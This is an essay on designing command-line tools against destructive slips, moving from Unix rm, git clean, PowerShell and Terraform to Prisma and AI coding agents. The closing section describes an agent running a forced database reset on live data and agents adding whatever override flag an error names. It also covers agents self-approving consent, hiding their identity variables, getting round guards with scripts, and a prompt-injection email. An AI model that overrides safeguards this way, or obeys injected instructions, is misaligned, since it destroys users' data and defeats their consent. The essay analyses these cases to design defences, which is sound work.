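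Norman's classification helps to explain how particular commands go wrong. In a capture error, a more familiar action takes over from the intended one. In a description error, the person specifies the action too loosely and something else fits the description. In a mode error, the person does the right thing for a state the system is not in, like the users who typed text into `ed` while it was waiting for commands. All of these turn up in the stories of lost files that Garfinkel, Weise and Strassmann (1994), in *The UNIX-HATERS Handbook*, collected from mailing lists and Usenet:

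- One user was removing parts of an old system, typing `rm -r ./etc` and then `rm -r ./adm`, where the period means the current directory. When he reached `./bin` he left out the period and deleted `/bin`, which holds the system's basic commands. This looks like a capture error, because people type `/bin` far more often than `./bin`.
- Matthew Wiener, an experienced user, typed `!r`, which makes the shell repeat the most recent command beginning with r. He had forgotten that this was `rm -r *`, which he had run in a different directory. The description fitted the wrong command, and he was also in the wrong place for it. Wiener had never bothered to write himself a safer `rm` because he did not delete files by mistake.
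- Another poster described typing `rm *>o` instead of `rm *.o`. On an American keyboard, the asterisk needs the shift key, and the period and the `>` share a key. Anyone who releases shift a moment late tells the shell to delete everything and put the output, which is nothing, into a file called `o`.

More knowledge of Unix would not have prevented any of these. Wiener reported that this was the only time he had deleted or overwritten files by mistake, which shows that a clean record is weak evidence that a user will not lose files this way.

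Norman later drew a wider conclusion from the loss of Phobos 1, a Soviet spacecraft that went out of control on its way to Mars in 1988. According to the report he quoted from *Science*, a ground controller had left one letter out of a series of commands, and the result triggered a test sequence meant only for use on the ground. *Science* called this "malignant bad luck", but Norman asked why nobody called it bad design. He argued that if radio noise had corrupted the message, engineers would have blamed the designers for not using an error-detecting code. He thought human error was at least as predictable as noise, so designers should plan for it too.

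The comparison shows that a protection has to supply redundancy. An error-detecting code adds redundancy so that a small corruption turns a valid message into an invalid one, which the receiver can reject. Unix commands have very little redundancy. `rm paper*` and `rm paper *` differ by one character and are both valid, as were the order the controller meant to send to Phobos and the one he sent. If `rm` made users state how many files they expected to delete, someone who meant to delete two papers would type 2, the shell would supply six names, and `rm` could refuse. GNU's `-I` option, which prompts before deleting more than three files, is a crude version of this check. But redundancy makes people type or read more on every correct command, which the designers of Unix had worked hard to avoid.

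Protections against slips may do nothing about mistakes, which can also cause disasters. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a false warning of a missile attack. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), a book excerpt, treats this as a mistake because he intended to send the alert. The software had a confirmation step, but the Federal Communications Commission criticized it for using the same screens and wording for drills as for real alerts, and for letting one person both issue and confirm an alert. A person who has decided on the wrong action will normally confirm it. New information (such as the word "drill"), a second person, or a way to undo the action can help.

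### The Unix-Haters and the missing undelete

The *Handbook* grew out of a mailing list that Michael Travers started in 1987 for programmers who had to switch to Unix from other systems. Its tone is abusive, but its section on `rm` makes a more precise argument than Norman's. Garfinkel and colleagues gave four reasons why Unix users lose files. The system kept no old versions when a program replaced a file. Many programs deleted their input without checking that they had written their output. The shell expanded the asterisk before `rm` ran, so `rm` could not ask for confirmation of `rm *` as Microsoft's DOS did for `del *.*`. And Unix had no undelete command.

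They suggested that the shell could save the original command line and pass it to the program it starts, perhaps in an environment variable, a named value that a program inherits. `rm` could then detect the asterisk and the space before it. This would restore the lost information without giving the shell a list of dangerous commands, but it would not stop O'Keefe's loop.

Their comparison with other systems is the strongest part. Tenex, an operating system that they say had the feature by 1974, deleted files in two steps, as did the Macintosh ten years later. Deleting a file marked its space as available and moved its entry to a list of deleted files, and the system reclaimed the space only when the user purged the list or the disk filled up. This largely answers the objection that Norman's `deleted` directory wasted storage, because the space can be reused when it is needed. The two Stanford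 students whose shell Nowicki praised had copied the same feature from TOPS-20, a descendant of Tenex. Undelete therefore didn't require later or larger computers.

With undelete, someone who wants a confidential file gone needs a separate command to make sure. Undelete also doesn't bring back a file that `cp` has overwritten, so the authors listed old versions as a separate feature.

A user could add undelete to `rm` himself, but the *Handbook* casts doubt on such repairs. On Phil Agre's system, `rm` only renamed files so that an `undelete` command could restore them. This made him less careful, but the delete command in his text editor, Emacs, still destroyed files permanently, so he had to remember each time which kind of deletion he was performing. Randal Schwartz, a system administrator, begged people not to redefine standard commands. He warned that scripts would stop at prompts or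 fill the disk with files they were supposed to remove, and that users would come to assume they could undo anything.

Gwyn's side used similar stories to argue against protection. Garfinkel and colleagues accepted the stories but concluded that protection belonged in the file system, where it would cover every program that deletes files. On this view, Agre ran into trouble because protection covered one way of deleting files but not another. Their argument also explains why users could not solve the problem by writing better aliases.

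The *Handbook* is weaker on numbers. It claims, without giving counts, that people lose files more often under Unix than under any other system and that the cost "probably runs in the millions of dollars annually". It does report that a request to a Usenet group for administrators' horror stories drew 300 messages within 72 hours, most of them about lost files. The replies show that experienced people lose files, but a request for horror stories can't show how often, or whether users of other systems had fewer to tell. The *Handbook*'s objection to the group's list of frequently asked questions is stronger. The list told anyone who typed `rm * .foo` by accident to "consider it a rite of passage", which few industries would say to their customers about a known hazard.

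One story in the collection shows that even an unpopular protection can work. A novice had accidentally created a file named `*` and tried to remove it with `rm *`. The deletion stopped early because one of his first files alphabetically was write-protected. It probably stopped at the prompt for write-protected files that Gwyn had criticized, which seems to have saved most of the directory.

The editors invited Dennis Ritchie to reply and printed his "anti-foreword" at the front of the book. He called them envious malcontents and romantic keepers of memories, and said the systems they missed were not only out to pasture but "fertilizing it from below". He asked why they had not escaped if Unix was a prison with no coherent design. He also told them that they sometimes wanted what they already had but wished they had built it themselves, and sometimes wanted something different but could not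 persuade anyone to use it.

Ritchie has a point about adoption, since people did choose Unix over systems with better protection. But they chose it as a whole, for its price, portability and pipes as well as for `rm`, so its popularity is weak evidence for any one of its defaults. Norman suggested in his foreword to the same book that giving Unix away to universities had a lot to do with its success. Ritchie also granted that the book was full of "apposite observations, many well-conceived", and he did not defend `rm` or explain why Unix should lack an undelete.

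### Fail-safe defaults in computer security

Computer security specialists had already settled a similar question in favor of caution. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed a principle called fail-safe defaults, under which a system should deny access unless a rule allows it.

In a large system, designers will fail to think carefully about some of the files. If the default is to refuse access, a legitimate user who can't open one of those files will soon complain, and the mistake tends to be easy to correct. If the default is to allow access, anybody can read the file, and the mistake may go unnoticed until an intruder finds it.

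If `rm` wrongly refuses a deletion, the user sees the refusal at once and can rerun the command with an override flag. A mistaken deletion happens silently, and the user may not notice it for weeks. When designers can't tell which deletions are accidental, this difference in harm is a reason to err towards refusing.

The rest of the analogy is weaker. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about protecting information from "unauthorized use or modification", but the person who types `rm paper *` is authorized to delete every file. A permission system checks who is acting, so it would allow the deletion. It also usually requires a decision only once, when someone grants access to a file, whereas a protective default on `rm` makes the operator repeat his decision with every deletion, so the burden grows with use. And in a secure system, people normally can't grant themselves access, while a user who mistypes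 a command can also use the flag that overrides the protection.

A partial guard can help more against accidents than against attacks. An attacker looks for an unguarded route, so guarding six routes out of ten may achieve nothing. But if accidents are spread evenly over ten kinds of command, a guard on six of them prevents up to six accidents in ten. O'Keefe's observation that a loop gets past any check on `rm *` would be a serious objection to a security measure, but it is a minor one to a safety measure, because few people type a destructive loop by accident. However, Agre's experience suggests that people who learn to rely on a partial guard may take more risks where it is missing.

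### What designers now advise

*Command Line Interface Guidelines*, a recent guide to writing command-line tools, combines much of Norman's case with the practical concerns of his opponents. Early Unix programmers assumed that other programs would be the main users of their tools, but many command-line programs now have mostly or only human users. Prasad, Firshman and colleagues, two of whom helped create the software tool Docker Compose, therefore want designers to put human users first.

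*Command Line Interface Guidelines* treats a terminal session as a conversation, in which people try a command, read the error and try again. A good tool can take part by showing where the user is in a long process, offering a dry run of a complex operation, and confirming that everything looks right before the user does "something scary". The guide also advises against silence for the reason Norman gave, that users who see no output can't tell what has happened. The title of designer Wichary's blog post, *It’s rare that printing nothing at all is the best default behavior*, comes from the guide.

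The guide keeps most of what the defenders of pipes wanted. Tools should still combine with each other, return a proper exit status and send messages to standard error. The guide advises designers to confirm dangerous actions but never to require a prompt, so scripts must have a way to confirm in advance, such as a flag. A tool that prompts only when somebody can answer, and accepts a flag otherwise, addresses McIlroy's objection to interactive input.

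The guide also warns about tools that guess. If a user types a command that doesn't exist, a program may suggest the one he probably meant, but running it for him can be dangerous, especially if it changes something. The input might be a typing error, or it might come from a deeper misunderstanding. Gwyn complained of the same crude guessing in 1988. A protective default like those the guide recommends doesn't need to guess, because it shows the user what is about to happen and lets him decide.

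The advice is to confirm only dangerous commands, so designers have to judge danger. The cases that Norman and the *Handbook* collected suggest considering how much is at stake and the chance of getting it back. If someone deletes a single file by name on a system with undelete, a question would only repeat the command they just typed. `ed`'s warning about unsaved work appears only when there is work to lose, so it is almost no burden. An asterisk that expands to hundreds of files is a good reason to show the list first. For something large and irreplaceable, such as a company's live database, a tool can make the user type its name before deleting it. That adds the redundancy that the Phobos command lacked, since a stray keystroke can't produce the right name by chance. It would still not stop someone who has the wrong database in mind and types its name correctly.

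## Tools that preview first and destroy only on request

A tool that makes people type a database's name before deleting it can compare what they want deleted with what it is about to delete, which a simple yes would not allow. Several tools build on this idea to take a middle position between Norman and Gwyn. They can still destroy data and need not ask any questions, but they destroy nothing unless the command explicitly requests it. Experts and scripts can still do everything in one line, and someone who presses Return before adding that request loses nothing. How much this protects people depends on how precisely they must specify what the tool may delete.

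### `git clean` does nothing until told

Git, the version-control program that most programmers use, saves the history of the files its user asks it to track. `git clean` deletes files that Git does not track, so Git can't restore them. In Norman's directory, if Git tracked only `thesis.txt`, plain `git clean` would stop with an error. `git clean -n` would list the other four files, `git clean -i` would let the user choose among them, and `git clean -f` would delete all four without asking.

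According to an early manual page, `git clean` at first required `-f` or `-n` only if the user had turned on `clean.requireForce`, which protected people who already knew the danger. In late 2007 Junio Hamano, Git's maintainer, turned the setting on by default, explaining that too many people had typed `git clean` when they meant `make clean`. By convention, `make clean` removes only files that a build can recreate. The mix-up looks like what Norman calls a capture error.

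The new default confused people who had never heard of the setting. Git refused to clean, with an error message that `clean.requireForce` was not set. In a later change to Git, Michael J Gruber wrote that this "leaves the user wondering why force is required when requireForce is not set". He reworded the message to explain that the setting defaults to true, and corrected the manual's description of it. By version 2.44, Git's description of the command was that it does nothing unless given `-f`, `-i` or `-n`.

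`git clean` requires additional flags to delete the kinds of files that people are more likely to regret losing. Without `-d`, it normally leaves untracked directories alone "to avoid removing too much", according to the Git manual page. It deletes files that the project tells Git to ignore, which often include private settings as well as compiled code, only with `-x`. If an untracked directory is itself a Git repository, and so may hold the only copy of another project's history, the user must type `-f` twice to delete it. But the flags can be combined, and someone who types `git clean -ffdx` from habit approves every category without thinking about any of them.

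The flags also select categories of files rather than specific files. `git clean -n` and `git clean -f` each make their own list, so if another program saves a new file in the directory between the two runs, the second run deletes it even though the preview never showed it.

### PowerShell compares two ratings

In PowerShell, a shell Microsoft released in 2006, the person who writes a command and the person who runs it both help determine whether it asks for confirmation. The author rates the command's impact as Low, Medium or High. The user can set `$ConfirmPreference` to any of the same three levels, or to None to turn off automatic confirmation. PowerShell asks for confirmation when the command's impact is at or above the user's setting.

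PowerShell asks for confirmation when a command's impact rating is at least as high as the `$ConfirmPreference` setting, which defaults to High. `Remove-Item`, PowerShell's counterpart to `rm`, is rated Medium, so it normally deletes a file without asking. `Clear-RecycleBin`, which permanently deletes the files in the Windows recycle bin, is rated High, so it asks. A cautious user can make `Remove-Item` ask too by typing `$ConfirmPreference = 'Medium'`. For a single command, `-Confirm` forces the question and `-Confirm:$false` suppresses it.

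Commands that take part in this scheme also accept `-WhatIf`, which is a dry run. In Norman's directory, a user could type:

```
Remove-Item * -WhatIf
```

PowerShell prints five lines, one for each file, beginning with one like this:

```
What if: Performing the operation "Remove File" on target "C:\work\budget.txt".
```

The command deletes nothing when run with `-WhatIf`, but the same line without it deletes all five files. The preview is fairly trustworthy because it comes from the code that does the deleting. Just before each destructive step, the command calls the function `ShouldProcess`, which prints the preview if the user typed `-WhatIf`, prompts for confirmation if the ratings call for it, and otherwise lets the command proceed. If an author had to write the preview separately, it could easily stop matching what the command does.

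Norman's slip also does no damage in PowerShell, for an unrelated reason. PowerShell separates list items with commas, so `Remove-Item paper *` is an error because the command doesn't accept a second bare word. To delete both, a user would have to type `paper, *`, and few people type a comma by accident. PowerShell also passes the asterisk to `Remove-Item` unexpanded, so the command has the information that the Unix-Haters wanted `rm` to have, but it doesn't use it to decide whether to ask for confirmation.

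Each command has one impact rating, set by its author, so `Remove-Item` is rated the same whether it deletes a scratch file or the only copy of a thesis. A user who lowers the confirmation threshold to protect the thesis is also asked about scratch files. The confirmation prompt offers "Yes to All", which approves the current file and everything the command has not yet reached.

`-WhatIf` also works only if the command's author has added support for it. A simple PowerShell function that doesn't declare support treats `-WhatIf` as a spare argument, ignores it and runs for real. Someone who relies on the option would discover this only after the function had made its changes.

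### Terraform carries out a saved list

Terraform, which HashiCorp released in 2014, sets up cloud servers, databases and networks to match a description in text files. It keeps a record, called the state, of everything it has built. `terraform plan` checks the current condition of those things with the cloud provider, compares it with the description, and lists what it would create, change or destroy.

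Suppose an engineer decides that a database called `main` in the text files should be called `orders`, and edits the name. Terraform finds that `main` has gone from the description and `orders` has appeared. Unless the engineer adds a note that one has become the other, the plan is to destroy the first database and create an empty second one. It ends with a summary:

```
Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
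```

The engineer expected a change of label and sees a deletion. The edit looked harmless, but a tool that acted at once would have destroyed the database. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes any plan to destroy a marked item fail. It does not help here because it is part of the item's entry in the text files, and renaming the entry removes the old one along with its protection.

Plain `terraform apply` makes a new plan, displays it and waits for the user to type "yes". With `-auto-approve`, it carries out the new plan, whatever it contains, without asking. A more careful method is to save the plan with `terraform plan -out=tfplan`, which lets a colleague read it, and then run `terraform apply tfplan`. The second command carries out the saved plan without asking, because passing it the file counts as approval. Terraform therefore applies the same plan that was previewed, whereas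 `git clean` makes separate lists for the preview and the deletion, which can differ.

A saved plan can go out of date, and Terraform detects this only in some cases. Terraform's state has a serial number that rises with each change, and the saved plan includes the number it started from. If a colleague has applied another change in the meantime, the numbers differ and Terraform rejects the plan as stale. It does this even if the two changes are unrelated, so on a busy team one change can force everyone to plan and review again.

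Changes made outside Terraform don't alter the serial number. If someone edits a server's settings on the cloud provider's website after the plan, `terraform apply tfplan` does not check for the edit and may overwrite it. In the worst case, an engineer approves deleting an empty database in the morning, a colleague loads a year of orders into it at noon, and applying the plan deletes it in the afternoon. The state describes the database but not its rows, so Terraform does not detect the new orders.

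### Prisma 8 removes the reset command

Prisma, a company whose software connects programs to databases, used to rely on override flags. Its `db push` command alters a database to match the tables and columns that a project's code describes. If the change would destroy data, the command stops, and `--accept-data-loss` makes it continue. `--force-reset` empties the database first. A separate command, `migrate reset`, wipes the database. Madden (2026) admits in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that older versions suggested running it whenever a database reached a state they could not manage. In July, Prisma (2026) extended its check for AI agents, introduced in version 6.15 (Prisma, 2025), to `--accept-data-loss`.

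Prisma 8 is a redesign with no reset command and no flag that restores one. Prisma (2026) made it the default download in August, although Prisma's *Overview* still labels it a release candidate, a version awaiting final approval. Developers describe the tables they want in a file called the contract, and `db update` compares the live database with it to work out the operations needed. The command asks before destroying data when run at a terminal, but in a script it refuses and lists each operation that would destroy data. According to Prisma's *generating a migration*, the more cautious `db init` only adds what is missing and stops if matching the contract would require losing anything.

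According to Madden, a script can accept the losses with `-y`, but only for the destructive operations in the current plan, such as dropping a particular column or table. He calls the older flags "blank cheques" because `--accept-data-loss` approved whatever the command turned out to destroy. `db update` can only make the database match the contract, so to empty a database, someone would first have to empty the contract, where code reviewers could see the change.

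This design is narrower than that of `git clean` or Terraform, because Prisma removes an ability instead of just putting it behind a flag. Developers often want to wipe a test database and start again, and they must now use another tool to do it. Gwyn would have objected, with some reason, because the other tool may have no protection at all. Madden concedes that Prisma can't stop a program that has the database password from opening its own connection and running any command. His answer is to make the safe route the easiest one, and Langston's experience with `del` suggests this is necessary.

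### How precisely the operator has to consent

Flags that look alike can behave differently. For example, a developer might edit a project's description to remove an old table, `Legacy`, and accidentally also delete the line for `phone`, a column in the `User` table, when both `Legacy` and `phone` hold data.

| Command | What the operator approves | What happens to `User.phone` |
|---|---|---|
| `db push --accept-data-loss` | any loss the change causes | lost |
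| `db update -y`, straight away | every loss in the plan made by that run | lost |
| `db update -y`, after reading a dry run | the same | safe if the reader notices it |
| `db update --delete Legacy` | the loss of `Legacy` | safe, because the run fails and names it |

The second row shows that `-y`, as Madden describes it, is closer to unconditional approval than he acknowledges. It approves a definite list, but the tool writes that list during the same run, and an operator who types `-y` from habit never sees it. The real improvements over `db push` are that there is no stronger flag than `-y` and that a run without it produces a list worth reading.

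The last row comes from the command's current documentation, which describes a stricter design than the one Madden described. Prisma's *db update* requires the operator to decide separately, by name, what happens to each model (Prisma's word for a table's description), field or table whose data would be lost. `--delete Legacy` allows one table's data to be deleted, while `--rename User.name:User.fullName` keeps a column's data under a new name. The general-purpose `--confirm` flag doesn't settle any of these decisions. A script's run fails with the code `CLI.CONSENT_REQUIRED` if it leaves one unsettled, and with `CLI.CONSENT_UNUSED` if it contains a `--delete` that matches nothing.

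The second error stops a team from leaving `--delete Legacy` in a script for good. The script fails the first time the flag has nothing left to delete, so someone has to take the flag out. Otherwise, the flag would silently allow the deletion of any later table with the same name.

Naming the target protects the data because the information comes from two places. The contract determines what would be destroyed and the command line determines what may be destroyed, so a mistake in one shows up as a disagreement with the other. Standard `rm` has only one source, the list of names, which serves as both instruction and consent, so a stray space corrupts both. Requiring `rm` users to be "specific" would achieve little, since someone who types `rm paper *` has already specified everything `rm` needs.

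Terraform also asks for approval of specific changes, but it writes the list itself, and the reviewer has to notice any wrong item. A developer who types `--delete Legacy` before seeing a list has to recall what should be deleted. A wrong item is hard to notice among two hundred correct lines, but if the change would also delete `User.phone`, its absence from the developer's command exposes the error without anyone having to spot it.

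This advantage is easy to lose, because when Prisma refuses a run, its error message lists the flags to add, and an operator in a hurry can copy them all, including `--delete User.phone`. Madden criticizes older tools for error messages that named the flag that bypassed the protection, and the new messages do this in more detail. The copied command is still better than `--accept-data-loss` because it names `User.phone`, which the operator or a reviewer may notice. But a copied flag doesn't come from the operator's own intention, so it is no longer an independent check.

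Precision also takes more typing, which Prisma reduces in two ways. Users don't have to approve dropping an index, a structure that speeds up searches and that the database can rebuild. Some names also cover a group. On the PostgreSQL database system, `--delete billing` approves the loss of every model in a section of the database called `billing`. A table there that isn't in Prisma's records, such as one someone created by hand, needs its own flag.

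### Previews that go unread or out of date

The most common objection to all these designs is that people don't read previews. Someone who runs `git clean -n` and gets eight hundred lines will look only at the first screen. Someone who sees a similar Terraform plan every day will tend to stop reading it, just as people stop reading prompts. A preview is arguably worse than a prompt here, because a prompt interrupts the operator, while a dry run helps only if someone thinks to request it. Making destruction opt-in partly answers this objection. Users may still not read the list, but the destructive run needs a different command from the preview, so a single careless Return can't trigger both.

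The layout of a preview matters too. Terraform puts its closing count, such as "1 to destroy", on the last line, where people look and can easily notice a number other than the zero they expected. Prisma 8 labels each operation in a planned change, including those that are "destructive", so an automatic check can hold up only the changes that lose data. A reviewer who sees one flagged change a month is more likely to stay alert than one who approves every change.

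Prisma's slower route, the *migration plan*, allows time for review before anything is deleted. A developer writes the planned change to a directory, a team reviews it with the rest of the code, and a second command applies it later. The questions about data loss come at the planning stage, and even `--yes` does not answer them. The delay creates the same problem that Terraform has with saved plans, so Prisma stores in each database a marker of the contract version it matches. Each planned change specifies its starting version and will not run on a database with a different one. As Madden points out, this also catches a change aimed at the wrong database, which even a careful review of the list of operations would not reveal.

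The marker describes tables and columns, so, like Terraform's serial number, it does not change when rows are added. Prisma does check the rows in some cases. When a change removes a permitted value from a required column, the update counts the rows that still contain that value and, if there are any, stops before altering anything. But someone who agreed to drop a column when it was empty will still lose any data added since. A tool could save the row count with the plan and refuse to run if the count had grown, but it would then refuse more often on a busy database, where nearly every count grows.

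### Commands that nobody can preview

A harder objection is that the good examples are all special cases. Git has a list of tracked files, Terraform has its state and Prisma has a contract. Each tool has a record of how things should be and performs a limited set of operations, so it can work out the consequences before acting. A Unix shell, by contrast, can run any program. Previewing `python tidy.py` would require determining what the script will do, and Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it would delete a file.

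The theorem is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds, since a preview that handled the twenty most common destructive commands would still be useful. But previews stop where one program hands work to another. `make -n` prints the commands that `make` would run, so it may show `rm -f *.o`, but the shell has not yet expanded the asterisk, so the user doesn't see which files would be deleted. Terraform can run the user's own scripts while it builds a server, and the plan doesn't show what those scripts will do. In a pipeline, the second program's targets may not exist until the first has finished. A user can easily preview `find . -name '*.tmp' | xargs rm` by dropping the last part, but only if they know that `find` on its own is harmless.

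Without a model, the remaining option is to run the command on a copy and look at the result. Madden says Prisma is preparing a service that would copy a live database and try the change on the copy. This approach handles operations too complicated to predict, but it takes time and storage in proportion to the data. It is also unsafe for commands that send email or delete something on another company's server, because the trial run would do so too.

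Generating a preview can itself destroy data. To calculate a change, earlier versions of Prisma replayed a project's whole migration history in a second, disposable database, which they wiped at the start of each run without asking. Users sometimes had to supply that database's address. If they gave the real database's address instead, `migrate diff --from-migrations`, a command for comparing two versions, erased the real tables and reported nothing. In August 2026 Prisma changed version 7 to stop with an error in that case. Version 8 doesn't need a disposable database because it plans changes by comparing two versions of the contract, without connecting to anything.

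## Four views on AI agents as the operator

Prisma redesigned its database commands largely because AI agents had begun to run them. In a coding agent, a language model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the model receives the output and exit status before writing the next one. This loop usually continues until the task is finished. Some users approve every command, while others only read a report at the end.

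In 1981, the person at the terminal typed the command, owned the files and suffered the loss, so Norman and Gwyn could treat these as one role. When an AI agent types the command, the files still belong to the user, and the command reflects the user's intention only as the agent understood it.

For example, a user might ask an agent to add a column for phone numbers to a test database, but the project's `.env` file, which stores settings such as database addresses, accidentally points to the live one. The change fails because the live database doesn't match the project's records, so the agent runs `prisma migrate reset --force` to start afresh. The command has no typo, so the error is a mistake rather than a slip, and `--force` skips the one prompt that might have revealed it. Programmers who have written about agents disagree about whether to change the tool for everyone, change it only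 for agents, restrict what the agent can reach, or keep the Unix style as it is.

### Tools should stop trusting the caller

In *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents*, Justin Poehnelt argues that command-line tools should check an agent's input as strictly as a web service checks input from strangers. He built a tool for Google Workspace, Google's office and email software, with agents as its main users. He found that people mostly make typos, while agents produce plausible input that is wrong in ways few people would think of.

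| An agent may send | What is wrong with it | What Poehnelt's tool does |
|---|---|---|
| `../../.ssh` as an output folder | it leads out of the project, to a folder whose name usually means login keys | writes only inside the current directory |
| `fileId?fields=name` as a file's ID | part of a web address has become attached to the ID | rejects `?` and `#` |
| `%2e%2e` | it is an encoded form of `..`, the parent directory | rejects `%` |
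| invisible control characters | nobody reading the command would see them | rejects them |

Poehnelt concludes that "the agent is not a trusted operator", partly because agents make errors and partly because attackers can manipulate them. Agents read emails and web pages, where an attacker can hide instructions, a technique called prompt injection. His example is an email that tells its reader to ignore earlier instructions and forward every message to the attacker. An agent's command may therefore carry out an attacker's intention instead of the user's. This makes part of the problem a matter of security as well as safety, and a partial guard is less useful against attacks than against mistakes.

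Arcjet's *Designing a CLI for AI agents* describes similar checks in a tool that controls the company's website-security rules. The tool rejects a site's ID where it expects a team's. It also never offers a "did you mean" suggestion after an unknown command, because Arcjet's engineers worry that an agent will take the suggestion as a sign that its command almost worked and run something it had no reason to run. *Command Line Interface Guidelines* allows such suggestions as long as the tool doesn't run them itself.

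Madden goes further and calls the cases where agents wiped databases "tool failures". He argues that an agent works towards an exit status of zero, so it treats a refusal as an obstacle and adds whatever flag the error message names. In his view, a sterner warning won't help and the tool should not offer the catastrophic action at all, which is why Prisma 8 has no reset command. Developers can also make Prisma check a running application's queries and reject any SQL `DELETE` statement that has no `WHERE` clause to select rows, because such a statement empties the whole table.

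Madden's claim is better as advice than as a judgment about who was to blame. The loss in the example happened because a command could wipe a database, an agent chose to run it, and a settings file had the wrong address. Fixing any one of these would have prevented the loss. The tool is a sensible place to start because one fix there covers every agent, including future ones. The tool is also the part that Prisma makes, and Madden was introducing a new version of it.

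The main difficulty is that input checks catch malformed commands, but a command that resets the wrong database is well formed, and so is `rm thesis.txt`. Gwyn's objection that a designer can't tell a stupid command from a clever one applies to agents as much as to people. A rule that checks only for a missing `WHERE` would allow `WHERE true`, which also selects every row.

Poehnelt's `--dry-run` has a similar limit. It checks a request on the user's machine without contacting Google, so it can catch an invalid request but can't show what a valid one would delete. To prevent valid but unwanted deletions, he relies on the more than a hundred files of agent instructions that come with the tool, which include rules such as always confirming with the user before a command that writes or deletes. These rules work only if the agent follows them, and he advises designers not to trust the agent.

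### Agents and people should get different defaults

Removing a command or adding a refusal also affects people who know what they are doing, such as Chambers, who cursed the checks in `rm`. A tool that could tell an agent from a person could interrupt only the agent. Prisma took this approach in version 6.15, released on 27 August 2025. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* (2025) lists six products whose agents the tool recognised at first: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit.

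If one of them runs the command from the example, the process goes as follows, according to Prisma's *reset* and to Sundarani (2026), in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md*:

1. Prisma refuses, with an error message that names the agent it has detected.
2. The message instructs the agent to stop and tell the user what it was about to do, including that the reset irreversibly destroys all data.
3. The agent must establish whether the database is for development or production, and ask for explicit consent.
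4. If the user consents, the agent sets an environment variable called `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` and runs the command again.

A person who types the same line gets an immediate reset. The refusal adds one exchange with the user, but the agent operating the tool can use it to explain the situation in words, which `rm -i` cannot do. The question about production is probably the most valuable part, because it concerns a fact that the user in the example had wrong, whereas "are you sure?" concerns only a decision that the user thinks they have already made.

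In Arcjet's command-line tool, a command that creates, changes or deletes a security rule changes nothing unless it includes `--confirm`. Without the flag, the command ends with exit status 4, which Arcjet reserves for this case, and prints a structured reply with a list of the intended changes and a second command. In Arcjet's example, the list shows that a rule on one site will allow 100 requests in 60 seconds. The agent shows the list to the user and, if the user approves, runs the second command exactly as printed.

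This avoids the two technical faults of `rm -i`, since the command never waits for input and its exit status shows that nothing has happened. The second command repeats each new value, so the user approves those specific values. But Arcjet's example doesn't show the old values, so a user can't tell whether the previous limit was 50 requests or 5,000.

Arcjet applies the rule to everyone and varies only the format of ordinary output, which is text at a terminal and structured data elsewhere. Its engineers accept that a person can no longer hurry through a prompt. Prisma 6.15 spares people that inconvenience, but it has to recognise agents correctly.

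Tools usually recognize agents by checking environment variables. *is-ai-agent 0.2.1*, a library for the Rust programming language, looks first for a variable named `AGENT`, then for product-specific ones such as `CLAUDECODE`. *is-ai-agent for Rust*, by the library's developer, sdairs, calls the method imperfect because agents have no standard way to identify themselves. Only a few of the smaller open-source agents seemed to have adopted `AGENT`. Vercel, a web-hosting company, promotes a different name, `AI_AGENT`, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, lists both names as standard.

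Prisma treats any agent that isn't on the list as a person. Prisma (2025) added Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in version 6.17, six weeks after the first release, and until then Codex could run the reset without the extra step. The list of guarded commands was also incomplete, and Prisma took almost eleven months to add `db push --accept-data-loss`. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended fail-safe defaults, which deny permission in unknown cases. Prisma's check grants it, so an empty database may be the first sign that an agent or command is missing from the lists.

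A tool can also mistake a person for an agent. Vercel's detector takes `COPILOT_GITHUB_TOKEN` as a sign of GitHub's Copilot agent, but the name suggests a login token, which people may leave set in their own shells. An agent can also remove an identifying variable, for example by putting `env -u CLAUDECODE` before a command. Checking for a terminal is no more reliable, because Python's standard library can imitate one.

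Some developers use the same signal to remove protection. *detect-coding-agent*, another Rust library, suggests that a program that detects it is running under an agent might "skip interactive prompts and use sensible defaults instead". That is reasonable for a prompt about output format, but for one about deletion it depends on whether the default is to refuse.

A bigger problem is that the tool can't verify who consented. Prisma receives a variable and Arcjet receives `--confirm`, and both look the same whether the user read the warning and agreed or the agent supplied the answer itself. Sundarani tells users to add a rule to their project's instructions that the agent must "never self-approve" Prisma's prompt, but concedes that such a file is only prose and enforces nothing. Arcjet presents its protocol as an extra defence in front of its servers, which still check whether the caller has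 permission. Proof of consent would have to come through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as a button on a web page where only the user has logged in.

### Confine the operator and leave the tools alone

Both approaches so far put the protection inside particular tools, so a default covers only its own command. An agent that can't run `prisma migrate reset` can send `DROP TABLE` to the same database through another program, and one whose `rm` prompts for confirmation can delete the files with a three-line Python script. Agents write such scripts routinely, so O'Keefe's observation about loops and `xargs` matters more for agents than for people.

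The alternative is to limit what the operator can reach, whatever command it runs. Suppose a user gives an agent a copy of Norman's directory inside a container, a sandbox with its own file system, and asks it to delete the two papers. If the agent runs `rm paper *`, it empties the copy, but the original still has all five files. The same is true if it uses a loop or a Python script. Every command is in effect a dry run, because the agent's changes reach the original only if the user copies them back. Before doing so, the user can compare the two directories, see five deletions instead of two, and reject the changes.

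Credentials can work the same way for data on other machines. A database account with permission only to read can't drop a table, however the agent phrases the request. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. They valued it partly because it limits the damage from accidents, so it applies better to an agent's mistakes than their principle of fail-safe defaults applies to `rm`.

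Sundarani assumes that agents will use any database address they find, and recommends a fresh database for each task. The `create-db` command makes a temporary one that deletes itself after 72 hours unless someone claims it. Before proposing a change to the real tables, the agent applies all the project's past database changes to the temporary database and runs the tests there. In the example, this would have kept the reset away from live data if the agent had used the new address instead of the one in `.env`.

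Some supporters of confinement think quite highly of agents. Pavel Panchekha, who sketched a shell for a person and a model to share, would trust the Claude model to control the person's running programs, but he would still like a permissions system underneath. Madden, who blames the tools, also says the real fix is to take the database password away from the agent. Prisma is preparing a service that would try a change on a copy, then back up the database just before making the change remotely, so the agent would hold only a token for requesting changes. The token's permissions would then matter a great deal, because dropping a table is also a change.

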